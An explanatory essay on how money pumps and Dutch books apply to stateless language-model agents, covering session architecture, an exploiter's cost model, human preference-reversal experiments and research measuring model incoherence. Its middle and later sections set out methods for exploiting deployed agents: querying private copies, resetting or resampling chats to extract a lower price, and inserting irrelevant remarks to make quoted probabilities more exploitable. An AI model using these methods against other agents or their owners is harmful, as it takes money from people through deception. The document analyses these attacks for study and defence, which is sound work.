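# How resettable copies, cheap queries and memoryless episodes change the exploitation of AI agents

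## Money pumps, Dutch books and how a deployed AI agent runs

In decision theory, exploiting an agent means profiting from its inconsistent or mistaken choices. The exploiter offers deals that the agent willingly accepts, but together they leave the agent poorer with nothing gained in return. A money pump exploits circular preferences, and a Dutch book exploits inconsistent probability judgments.

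Philosophers have mostly used money pumps and Dutch books as tests of rationality. Frank Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and later writers developed his remark into an argument that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. But both are also methods for taking money, and they apply to anything that trades, including software agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

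### A money pump with three goods

Suppose an agent owns camera A and has 100 dollars in the bank. Cameras B and C are for sale. A is the sharpest and heaviest, C is the least sharp and lightest, and B is in between on both. The agent prefers the sharper of two cameras unless it is much heavier, in which case the agent prefers the lighter one. So it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking from best to worst fits these preferences, and in that sense they are incoherent, though the rule behind them is not silly.

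A trader now offers C in exchange for A and a fee of 1 dollar. The agent prefers C to A by more than a dollar's worth, so it accepts and has C and 99 dollars. The trader then offers B for C and another dollar, and the agent accepts. Finally, the trader offers A for B and a third dollar, and the agent accepts again. It now has camera A, as it did at the start, and 97 dollars. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle.

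This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with but less money. The exact fee doesn't matter much. According to the Cambridge book *Money-Pump Arguments*, an agent that strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay at least some small amount for it, and any such amount is enough for the pump to work. In the book's example, a newly hired professor pays a dean 20 dollars a swap to cycle through three job contracts. The trader doesn't need bad intentions. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) imagines an ice-cream seller who may be a kindly old man charging a token fee so that people get the ice cream they want, but whose customer still loses money.

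The camera owner judged each offer as if it were the only one it would ever get, which decision theorists call myopic choice. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can do better by reasoning backwards from the last. Once it holds B, it will pay to return to A, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A and 97 dollars. Refusing would leave it with C and 99 dollars, which it prefers. It therefore makes the first swap and stops, having paid 1 dollar for a camera it prefers to A.

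But a trader can rearrange the offers so that foresight no longer protects the agent. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls one such arrangement the Upfront Money Pump. The trader first offers to end the trading if the agent pays a dollar to keep A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B for free, and if it refuses again, to swap A for C for free. The agent foresees that it would accept C at the last stage, so at the second stage it would take B, which it prefers to C. Its first choice is therefore between B and A minus a dollar. It prefers the latter and pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

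For exploitation to show that an agent is irrational, philosophers insist that the agent know the whole set-up beforehand, because a rational agent can also lose to someone who knows more. A trader who only wants the money doesn't need this condition, and can exploit an agent that fails to foresee the next offer just as well as one with foolish preferences.

### A Dutch book with two bets

The second construction uses betting quotients. An agent's betting quotient for an event is the price at which it will either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If its quotient for rain tomorrow is 0.6, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and it will sell the same ticket at that price. The quotient is usually assumed to equal the agent's probability for the event.

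Suppose the agent now prices rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.5, the same numbers *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses as its example. The exploiter sells the agent one ticket on each outcome.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Agent's total, in dollars | −0.10 | −0.10 |

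The agent has paid 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1. It gives rain a probability of 0.6, so the first ticket has an expected value of 0.60, which is what the agent paid, and the second was likewise fairly priced at 0.50. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities but together certain to lose it money. If the two prices had added up to less than 1, say 0.40 and 0.50, the exploiter would have bought both tickets from the agent, paying 0.90 for a guaranteed dollar. This is why the definition has the agent take either side of a bet.

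Any violation of the probability axioms allows a Dutch book, and betting quotients that obey the axioms allow none (given suitable limits on the bets). This result goes back to Bruno de Finetti, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn it into a test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They treat a model's stated probabilities as prices and use a linear program to compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

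A Dutch book produces a sure loss only if somebody places the bets and they settle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses. The agent may decline to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker, and a bookmaker who took the wrong side of both tickets would give it a sure gain. Real money changes hands only if the agent has the authority to spend it. A chatbot that says "60 percent" has not offered to trade at that price, so Andrews and Sarkar treat their profits as a measure of incoherence and not as financial returns.

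### What a language-model agent consists of

The *Claude Managed Agents overview* in Anthropic's developer documentation describes an agent as a model with its instructions and tools, and a session as a running instance of that agent. Here, a session means one run of an agent from a fresh start to its end, with nothing carried over from other runs unless somebody adds a memory. Six things determine what happens in a session and what it leaves behind.

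| Part | What it is | When the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that turn input text into output | Stay the same, for every session and every copy |
| Instructions | Text from the operator that sets the agent's task and limits | Stay, and the operator's software loads them again next time |
| Session text | Messages, tool results and reasoning so far | Drops out of the agent's input |
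| Random sampling | The element of chance in picking each next word | The next session makes new draws |
| Memory store | Files that the agent can read in later sessions | Stays, if the operator has provided one |
| Outside records | Bank balance, orders, signed contracts | Stay, whatever happens to the agent |

Within a session, the agent's past exists only as text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the basic interface to Claude keeps nothing between requests by default, so the calling software sends the full conversation each time. The caller can also write earlier replies itself and present them as the model's own. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state likewise calls each text request "independent and stateless", but OpenAI also offers stored conversations that software can resume in later sessions or on other devices.

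Programmers call a single request stateless, but here the word applies to whole sessions. A stateless agent's behaviour in one session does not depend on what happened in earlier sessions. It may follow a long negotiation from the first message to the last, then start the next one with no memory of it. The operator may still have the transcript, but this makes no difference to the agent unless someone feeds it back in.

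In random sampling, the model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each step, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Answers still vary in practice at that setting, which the AI company Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Callers also cannot always set the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any value they send, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

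A session on Anthropic's hosted agent service starts blank, and what the agent built up is lost when the session ends, but an operator can attach a memory store, which the agent sees as a folder of files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* lists two features that matter for exploitation. The operator can make a store read-only, so that the agent can read old notes but not record new ones. The service also saves a version of every change, so whoever controls the store can restore an earlier version. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a similar arrangement in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with one set of files for people's standing instructions and another for notes that Claude writes itself.

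Resetting the agent does not restore its bank balance, which is stored outside it. Suppose the camera owner from the earlier example is a stateless agent that goes round the pump once per session. The first session ends with camera A and 97 dollars. The second starts with that camera and balance, the same weights and instructions, and hence the same circular preferences, but with no text about earlier trades. It ends with camera A and 94 dollars. After ten sessions the account holds 70 dollars, and in none of them did the agent have a record of a previous round. If the agent read its bank statement at the start of each session, it would find a row of 1-dollar fees. If it acted on them, it would no longer be stateless, because the statement would be serving as its memory.

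A Dutch book can also span sessions. An agent might pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on rain in one conversation and 50 cents for a $1 bet on no rain in another, though each conversation is consistent on its own. If both purchases come out of one account, the account loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. Filbry and colleagues test for inconsistency within and across conversations by asking a model related questions in separate chats and then together in a single chat.

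### Copying, resetting, resampling and simulating

Four operations on a software agent are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical example, a hotel's website has an assistant that can agree on room rates, and a traveller wants a room for less than the listed 180 dollars. A rival hotel still has a human night clerk.

Copying, which is impossible with a human clerk, means running another instance of the same model. The traveller opens the assistant in two browser windows, presents herself as a student in one and as a business guest in the other, and compares the offers. Neither instance has access to the other's conversation. Researchers routinely use separate instances too. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, put each of their questions to an independent session to mimic a service that answers many unconnected users. The traveller can also rent the same model from its developer, or run it herself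 if the developer has published the weights, but that copy will lack the hotel's instructions unless she can guess them.

Resetting returns an agent to an earlier state. Suppose the traveller accidentally reveals, midway through the haggling, that every other hotel in town is full. She can open a new chat window, and the assistant will treat her as a first-time visitor. If the hotel keeps a memory store on its customers, she would also need access to that store. Somebody who calls the model directly and holds the transcript can delete just the last two messages and carry on from there. Cryptographers study opponents who can reset a device in this way. A reset does not change outside records, so any booking the assistant has already confirmed still stands. With the clerk, she can wait for the next shift and deal with someone else, but the first clerk will still remember what she said.

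Resampling means repeating the same request at the same point and keeping the answer one likes. The traveller asks for the room at 150 dollars, is refused, and presses the retry button until the agent agrees. Unlike a reset, which takes text away from the agent, resampling leaves the text alone and changes only the random draw. If the website has no retry button, she has to combine the two by opening a new window each time and typing the same words. Asking a human clerk twice is different because the clerk has heard the first request, so the second answer is a reply to a guest who keeps asking.

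Simulating means working out what an agent would do before dealing with it. Before she contacts the hotel, the traveller runs the same model on her own account, gives it the sort of instructions a hotel would write, and tests which prices it accepts. Nothing it says there binds the hotel. Of the four operations, this is the only one that is routinely possible with people, at least roughly. A friend who used to work the night desk can play the clerk and predict quite well what he will say to 150 dollars. The friend relies on a general impression of the clerk, whereas the traveller's copy has the same weights as the hotel's assistant. But the hotel's assistant will make its own random draws, so even with a perfect copy she can learn the odds of a yes at 150 dollars but not always the answer.

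## The argument that AI agents are cheaper to exploit than people

A person with circular preferences is a poor source of income. An exploiter has to discover the circle by talking to them, which takes time, and they may see through the trick after one round. With AI agents, copying and resetting seem to remove both obstacles. The argument that agents are therefore cheaper to exploit has five premises:

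1. An exploiter can study the target on copies.
2. Each attempt costs little.
3. The target does not learn from a loss.
4. What works on a copy also works on deployed agents.
5. The exploiter can collect the gain.

If all five are true, an exploiter can look for a weakness in private, use it many times for little money and keep the proceeds. People seem to differ in at least three ways. Nobody can buy a copy of a customer, haggling takes up an employee's time, and customers remember a bad deal.

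### What the premises require

To study the target on copies, the exploiter must find out which model the target runs on and give the copy similar instructions, tools and notes, most of which the target's operator may keep private. The developer must also tolerate the questioning, and it may notice an account that asks ten thousand times what a hotel room is worth. An exploiter who hosts the model's weights itself avoids this problem.

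An attempt is cheap only if everything that goes into it is cheap, and the text may be the smallest expense. Some sellers want a deposit or a verified phone number before they will deal. Losses from a ban or a lawsuit also count, even if only one attempt in a thousand leads to one. Whether an attempt is cheap enough depends on the likely return. A tactic that works once in a thousand attempts and brings in 20 dollars when it does earns an average of two cents per attempt, so it loses money if each attempt costs five cents.

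The target fails to learn only if it is stateless and nobody learns on its behalf. Even if the agent remembers nothing, an operator who reads the accounts, a bank that caps daily spending or a developer who retrains the model can end the exploitation. The exploitation also works only if the agent doesn't notice it within the session, at least until the exploiter has completed one round.

A tactic found on a copy transfers to a deployed agent if the weakness comes from something the two share, such as the weights. If the weakness comes from the operator's instructions, a copy without those instructions won't show it. A tactic can also work on the copy and fail on the deployed agent. For example, the bare model may give in to a hard-luck story, while a hotel's assistant built on it cannot go below the minimum price set in its booking software.

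Finally, the exploiter can collect only if the agent is authorised to spend or sign, the payment goes through and the owner cannot undo it. If a hotel's assistant books out a $180 room for $1, the hotel may refuse to honour the booking.

The exploiter needs the last premise, but it can work around some of the others. Without copies, it can experiment on the deployed agent and accept the failed offers. If its targets learn, it can move on to new ones. These substitutes cost money, so exploitation is profitable only if the gains exceed the total costs.

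### When exploitation pays

The exploiter's profit is

M(pv − c) − F

where F is the cost of finding the weakness, M the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, v the gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt. On average an attempt brings in pv and costs c. If pv is larger than c, the exploiter recovers F after F/(pv − c) attempts, and everything after that is profit. If pv is no larger than c, it never recovers F, however often it tries.

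Suppose an exploiter spends 500 dollars finding a sales pitch that makes shopping agents overpay by 20 dollars. The pitch works once in 200 attempts, so p is 0.005, and each attempt costs 5 cents. An attempt then brings in 10 cents on average, for a profit of 5 cents. The exploiter recovers the 500 dollars after about 10,000 attempts, about 50 of which succeed.

Now suppose that a human employee makes each attempt, at a cost of 2 dollars. The average attempt loses 1.90 dollars, and after 10,000 of them the exploiter is 19,500 dollars down. Other changes to the example have different effects:

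| Change to the example | Average gain per attempt, in dollars | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Search costs 1,000 dollars instead of 500 | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| An attempt costs 2 dollars instead of 0.05 | −1.90 | Never |
| The pitch works half as often | 0 | Never |
| Owners get half of the money back | 0 | Never |

Doubling the cost of the search only delays the profit, while halving the success rate or the gain eliminates it. So in this example, imperfect transfer or a decent refund policy protects the agents better than making their weaknesses harder to find.

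The formula uses a fixed p, but p would fall if targets learned from their losses. If the target is stateless, the exploiter can get all 50 successes from a single agent, as long as its account holds 1,000 dollars. If every target learned to avoid the exploit after one loss, the exploiter would need at least 50 different targets to break even.

### How people respond to a money pump

The best evidence on how fast people learn comes from experiments on preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) was the first paper to report it. The experiments paired bets of nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 percent chance of losing 1 dollar. The riskier bet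 gave a 33 percent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 percent chance of losing 2 dollars. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between such bets and, after about an hour of other work, named a selling price for each bet separately. No real money was involved. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give the odds more weight.

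In a third experiment, 14 students actually played the bets. Each made every choice and named every price three times, and only the last answers counted. Eleven still reversed on at least some pairs, and the experimenters interviewed them and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the interviewer explained how a money pump could exploit them, and two refused to change anything.

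Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of one interview with a student. He preferred the safer bet, which he valued at 400 points, but he valued the riskier one at 550. Lichtenstein talked him through one round of the money pump. She sold him the riskier bet for 550 points, swapped it for the safer one, and bought the safer one back for 401. Before the round was over, he remarked that he was losing money, and he ended it 149 points down. He conceded that his answers were inconsistent, but still said he would be happier playing the safer bet and would not accept that the riskier one was worth less than 400 points to him.

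People still reversed their preferences when the stakes were higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972; published in a journal in 1973), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Forty-four people, including seven professional dealers, completed games with their own money, and the largest loss was $82.75. When the bets were favourable, players who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 81 percent of the time. When the bets were unfavourable, the predicted reversal went in the opposite direction and occurred 76 percent of the time. The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' finding but confirmed it.

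Nobody in these experiments set out to take the subjects' money, so inconsistency cost the subjects little. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews a calculation by the economist Glenn Harrison, who put the cost of an inconsistent answer at about 12 cents even when the decision counted. The cost was low because the experimenters made random offers for the bets, and a subject who asked too much lost something only if the offer fell between the true value and the asking price. Braga thinks Harrison's figure is too low, because nobody can observe what a bet is truly worth to a subject. But instead of making random offers, an exploiter would sell at the higher price, buy at the lower one and keep the whole difference. Lichtenstein and Slovic end their 1971 paper by saying that people who use rough methods to price bets assume that the world, unlike the experiment, isn't designed to take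 advantage of them.

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) had the experimenter exploit subjects' inconsistent answers. As Braga describes it, subjects chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets. They knew that the experimenter could make any trade with them that fitted their answers, but not that he planned to run a money pump. For every pair on which a subject had reversed, he ran one round of the pump for real money. The subjects then repeated all the choices and pricings. Other subjects did both runs without a pump.

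| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per subject, with the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per subject, without it | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average gap between the two prices, with the pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Average gap between the two prices, without it | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent once a money pump has exploited them. The number of reversals is weak evidence for this, because the groups with and without the pump ended at almost the same level, and the pumped group fell further mainly because it had started higher. The size of the reversals is better evidence. Multiplying the number of reversals by their average size gives a rough estimate of an exploiter's takings. This estimate fell by nearly two thirds in the group with the pump and by over a third in the other group, so practice accounts for part of the drop. Even after a full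 set of losses, the average subject was still open to the pump on more than one pair in six.

Subjects learned much faster in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), where 83 people faced three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. Anyone who reversed immediately went through a round of the pump for real money, then faced the same pair again until their answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed 1.7 rounds on average to stop. Only five of those 29 reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third. Across all 83 subjects, 16 reversed on the second pair and seven on the third. Six of those seven had not reversed before, so they had not yet lost money to the pump.

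The two designs differ in how soon and how visibly the loss followed the mistake. In the 1985 experiment the pump came after eighteen decisions, while Chu and Chu's subjects lost money within moments and then saw the same two bets again. Chu and Chu's subjects also had no chance of playing the bets, so, as Braga points out, it didn't matter which one they liked. They could escape the pump by naming any consistent set of prices, so they may just have learned how to answer the experimenter.

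There is some evidence that the lesson carries over to other choices. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) cites later experiments in which people who had been through a pump also gave more consistent answers to hypothetical questions about seeing wildlife. Just explaining the pump with made-up examples had a similar effect. But when Loomes and colleagues had people trade in repeated markets with no pump, preference reversals did not die away, since ordinary buying and selling doesn't show people which of their preferences is costing them money.

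Economists also disagree about how much of the inconsistency is stable. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined existing data and found that fixed preferences plus random error explained the results where subjects had an incentive to state their true values. Lichtenstein and Slovic had tested a simple error model on their own data and rejected it. The difference matters because an exploiter can return to a stable reversal repeatedly but has to catch a random error when it occurs.

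People can learn from a single round if the loss is immediate and obvious. But a stateless agent that started a new session for every round of Chu and Chu's experiment would reverse its preferences as often in the hundredth round as in the first.

### Noticing after a round or two

*Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an internet forum post, asks why such examples are so hard to find when circular preferences are common. It suggests, among other reasons, that the right conditions are too specific for an exploiter to find, that the gain per trade is too small and that people recognise the trick and refuse to play. Readers proposed casinos as an example, but others objected that gamblers may be getting excitement for their money. One reader suggested penny auctions, in which people pay for every bid, though customers seem to gradually realise what is happening and leave.

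People who admit to inconsistent preferences often defend them by saying that nobody could exploit them repeatedly, because they would notice after a round or two and stop dealing with that person. The usual reply is that there may be more than one exploiter. Once others know about the weakness, each can exploit it for one round and move on, and over the years the victim loses as much as a single persistent trader would have taken.

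The strength of this reply depends on what the victim learns. Someone who concludes only that a particular trader is dishonest remains exposed to all the others, whereas correcting the preference protects against every trader. Most of Chu and Chu's subjects seem to have corrected their preferences, at least for the length of the experiment, since they gave consistent answers about bets they had not seen before. The student in the transcript learned neither lesson. He spotted the loss at once but still preferred the same bet, so a different trader with a less obvious offer might have exploited him again.

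When the targets are people, the reply also depends on a good deal of organisation among the exploiters. They have to tell each other who is vulnerable and to what, or each has to search separately. One exploiter is enough against a stateless agent, because the agent won't remember it when it opens a new session. The agent therefore never reaches the second round, in which it would have noticed the exploitation.

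A fresh session may even make some weaker pumps reusable. Another forum post, *Money pumping*, distinguishes strong pumps, which return the victim to its starting point, from weak ones, which leave it somewhere else. An exploiter can profit from a weak pump only once per set-up, and then has to wait until the same situation recurs. Restarting the agent returns it to its starting state on demand but doesn't restore what it owned, so the exploiter still has to wait if the pump depends on the agent's possessions.

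### The cost of finding an inconsistency

Finding a circle in a victim's preferences takes computation as well as conversation. One reader of *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* argues that if finding it costs more than a pump can earn before the victim catches on, nobody can profitably pump that victim. On this view, exploitation is a contest of computing power in which the exploiter looks for inconsistencies and the victim tries to remove them.

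The objection is strong where victims learn. Chu and Chu's subjects lasted 1.7 rounds on the first pair. At 20 dollars a round, an exploiter could afford to spend at most 34 dollars studying each person, minus the cost of the attempts. This limit disappears if the target forgets, or if the same finding works on thousands of agents. The exploiter can then spread the cost of a search, whether 500 dollars or 50,000, over repeated attempts until somebody fixes the weakness or the money runs out.

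An AI agent's preferences are also easier to search than a person's. To find every cycle in an agent's preferences among 100 goods, an exploiter can ask about each pair, which takes 4,950 questions. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 14 hours and would probably give up or become suspicious. At an assumed 5 cents a question, a copy of the agent would answer them all for about $250.

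Cheap questions also help the agent's operator, who can put the same 4,950 questions to its own copy and correct the answers before anyone attacks. But the operator has to check every good the agent might trade, while an exploiter needs only one circle of preferences that the operator missed. The operator must also pay for the check even if no exploiter turns up.

### Whether automated persuasion makes people cheap to approach

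Reaching a person increasingly costs less than the employee time assumed in the comparison so far, because a language model can write a personal message and carry on the conversation that follows for a few cents. If such a program replaces the 2 dollars of employee time in the invented example, an attempt on a person costs 5 cents, the same as an attempt on an agent. The exploiter then profits from people too if more than one in 400 of them loses 20 dollars.

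Exploiters of people don't strictly need copies either, because a weakness that many people share can be found in some and exploited in others. Similar bets produced preference reversals in students and in casino patrons, including professional card dealers. An exploiter can try twenty versions of a message on a few thousand people and send the most effective one to everybody else. This is cruder than questioning a copy, and it alerts some of the people in the trial, but it costs little and requires no knowledge of any particular victim.

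Loomes and colleagues suggest that people avoid confidence tricks less through consistent preferences than through simple rules, such as not responding to unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. Someone who follows such a rule ignores the offer before any persuasion begins, however cheap the offer was to send. The rule lowers p in the formula, and may lower it further as automated messages become more common and people ignore more of them. Subjects in the pump experiments could not use this rule because they had agreed in advance to honour any trade that fitted their answers.

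Some AI agents are in the same position as those subjects. A hotel puts an assistant on its website so that strangers can make it offers, and the assistant would be useless if it ignored unsolicited ones. But an agent that buys only from sellers its owner has approved could ignore unsolicited offers as easily as a person can. Cheap persuasion therefore narrows the gap between agents and people most for this second kind of agent, which is about as hard to approach as a cautious person.

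## Finding an agent's inconsistencies by questioning copies

An exploiter can question copies of an AI agent in private before offering the agent a trade. The exploiter asks a copy many related questions, each in a fresh session, treats the answers as prices, and uses a computer to search for a set of trades that would make money at those prices. Researchers use the same method to measure how consistent language models are, so their results show roughly what an exploiter would find and what the search would cost.

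### Turning stated probabilities into a Dutch book

Let z be a stock's return tomorrow divided by the standard deviation of its recent daily returns, which puts z between −1 and 1 on most ordinary days. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but in another session the model gave the whole range from −1 to 1 a probability of 0.8167, which is 0.0334 higher.

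The exploiter therefore buys both parts from the agent and sells it the whole. Suppose each ticket pays a third of a dollar if it wins, so the total stake (the combined face value of the three tickets) is 1 dollar. The exploiter pays 13.33 and 12.78 cents for the parts and receives 27.22 cents for the whole, a gain of 1.11 cents. If z lands in either part, the exploiter collects 33.33 cents on the ticket for that part and pays the agent the same amount on the ticket for the whole. If z lands outside the range, nobody pays anything. Either way the exploiter keeps the 1.11 cents, a guaranteed profit of 0.01113 dollars per dollar staked.

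Anyone can work out the stakes for three events by hand. For larger sets, Andrews and Sarkar have a computer solve

ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

where pᵢ is the model's stated probability for event i and bᵢ is the exploiter's stake on it, positive if it buys the ticket and negative if it sells. The index j runs over all the possible outcomes, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the exploiter's net gain in outcome j. The minimum picks out the worst outcome for the exploiter, and the maximum chooses the stakes that make this worst outcome as good as possible. Andrews and Sarkar call the result the arbitrage profit. It is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent.

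The arbitrage profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the example, raising the probability of each part by 0.01113 and lowering that of the whole by the same amount makes the parts sum to the whole, and no smaller set of changes would achieve this.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes the measure as a way to test and train models. A tester can use it without knowing how events turn out, because it requires only the model's own answers. For the same reason, an exploiter can calculate its profit before the event. Andrews also suggests having a second model invent new questions based on earlier results, which would automate much of the search.

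Adding questions to a set can only raise the arbitrage profit or leave it unchanged. But the calculation grows with the number of possible outcomes, and twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking a large set of logically related claims for every possible Dutch book is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Looking for books of only two or three tickets is easy, however, so the difficulty mainly affects an operator who wants to rule out every Dutch book.

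### How much incoherence the questions reveal

Andrews and Sarkar posed 365,100 questions to 15 models about 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date in late 2025. They gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that a future return would fall in a certain range. The basic test divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible.

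Every model was incoherent to some degree. The mean arbitrage profit per dollar staked ranged from $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At the 5 cents a question assumed earlier, the 14 questions cost 70 cents. To earn that back, an exploiter would have to stake about $339 against GPT-OSS-120B or $3.51 against Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, though the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

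Most of the detailed experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar questioned five times about each event. It gave the same answer all five times in 95 percent of cases, and averaging the five answers reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly, so random sampling is not the main cause of its incoherence. An exploiter who asked such a model for a price once could be fairly confident of getting the same price again.

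The wording of the request mattered more. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes that had little or nothing to do with the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and most of them made the answers less coherent. Some notes raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from a cheerful remark about the stock and from a guess of 70 percent that the requester admitted was uninformed. A counterparty that can write to the agent can easily add such remarks. Useful information didn't always help. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but a recent headline about the company made them less so.

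Questions linking events exposed further inconsistencies. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and then added questions about both at once, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024, more than the entire basic figure for GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate comparison with the number of events held fixed, sets with closer logical links also produced more incoherence, so the extra questions alone don't explain the rise.

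Asking about all 14 events in a single request instead brought the arbitrage profit close to zero. Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions about politics, technology and other news. Across separate chats, models gave answers open to a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and probability rule. Within one chat, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models can apply the rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers, but a stateless agent that quotes one price per session never can.

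An agent could protect itself by estimating the probabilities of related events together before quoting any of them. It would still have to guess which events an exploiter might ask about, and each quote would take more work to produce.

### One event at two prices

In the simplest Dutch book, the exploiter asks about the same event in two formats, buys a ticket at the lower price and sells one at the higher price. Whatever happens, the two payouts cancel and the exploiter keeps the difference in price.

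Dragonevskiy tried this on four small open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models judged claims about topics such as capital cities and mountain heights, both as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. Within a single format, the median guaranteed profit on the main types of book was at most 0.024 per dollar staked. Across the two formats, the mean profit ranged from 0.021 to 0.151. The comparison is rough, because a few very profitable cases raise a mean more than a median. A profit of 0.15 corresponds to a price gap of 30 cents, because the exploiter splits each dollar staked between two tickets.

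The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly consistent about capitals, but median profits were 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. Dragonevskiy attributes this to gaps in the model's knowledge. If that is right, an exploiter should ask about subjects on which a model's knowledge is incomplete. Consistency in this model was also not always a good sign, because it gave answers close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and an agent that is certain of everything can be coherent but badly wrong.

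Dragonevskiy also proves that training a model only to predict text can produce such price gaps. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and the other half deny it. Those who assert it write in English 60 percent of the time and in Russian 40 percent, and those who deny it do the reverse. A perfect text predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.6 in English and 0.4 in Russian. An exploiter can buy a 1-dollar ticket in Russian for 40 cents, sell one in English for 60 cents, and keep the 20-cent difference.

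A bigger model or more text wouldn't close this gap, because the prediction is correct for the training data, where the language of a text is evidence about who wrote it. But a customer's choice to ask in Russian is no evidence about whether the claim is true, and a pure text predictor has not learned the difference.

Developers can train for consistency as well as for prediction. Dragonevskiy penalised a model with 1.5 billion parameters by the amount an ideal exploiter could earn from it, and rewarded it for accuracy. The mean profit across formats fell from 0.097 to 0.041, and the median profit from pricing a claim and its negation inconsistently fell from 0.237 to 0.0015. The model was slightly more accurate on facts than one trained only on the task. The same method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four training runs produced a model that did little better than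 chance on facts.

### Looking for preference cycles

Asking a copy to choose between every pair of 50 options takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 questions, which cost about $61 at 5 cents each.

If the copy has picked a winner in every pair, the exploiter only needs to look for cycles of three options. Suppose the copy picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, forming a cycle of four. If it also picked C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If it picked A over C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way, one option at a time, until three remain. The pump then takes three trades a round.

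Counting each option's wins is also a quick way to check for cycles. In a consistent ranking of 50 options, the best one wins 49 comparisons, the next wins 48, and so on down to 0. If two options have won equally often, the choices contain a cycle. Checking takes very little computing. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a demonstration of a software library for analysing choices, checked 150 sets of answers in half a second.

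In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models about every pair from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks. In a task with dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

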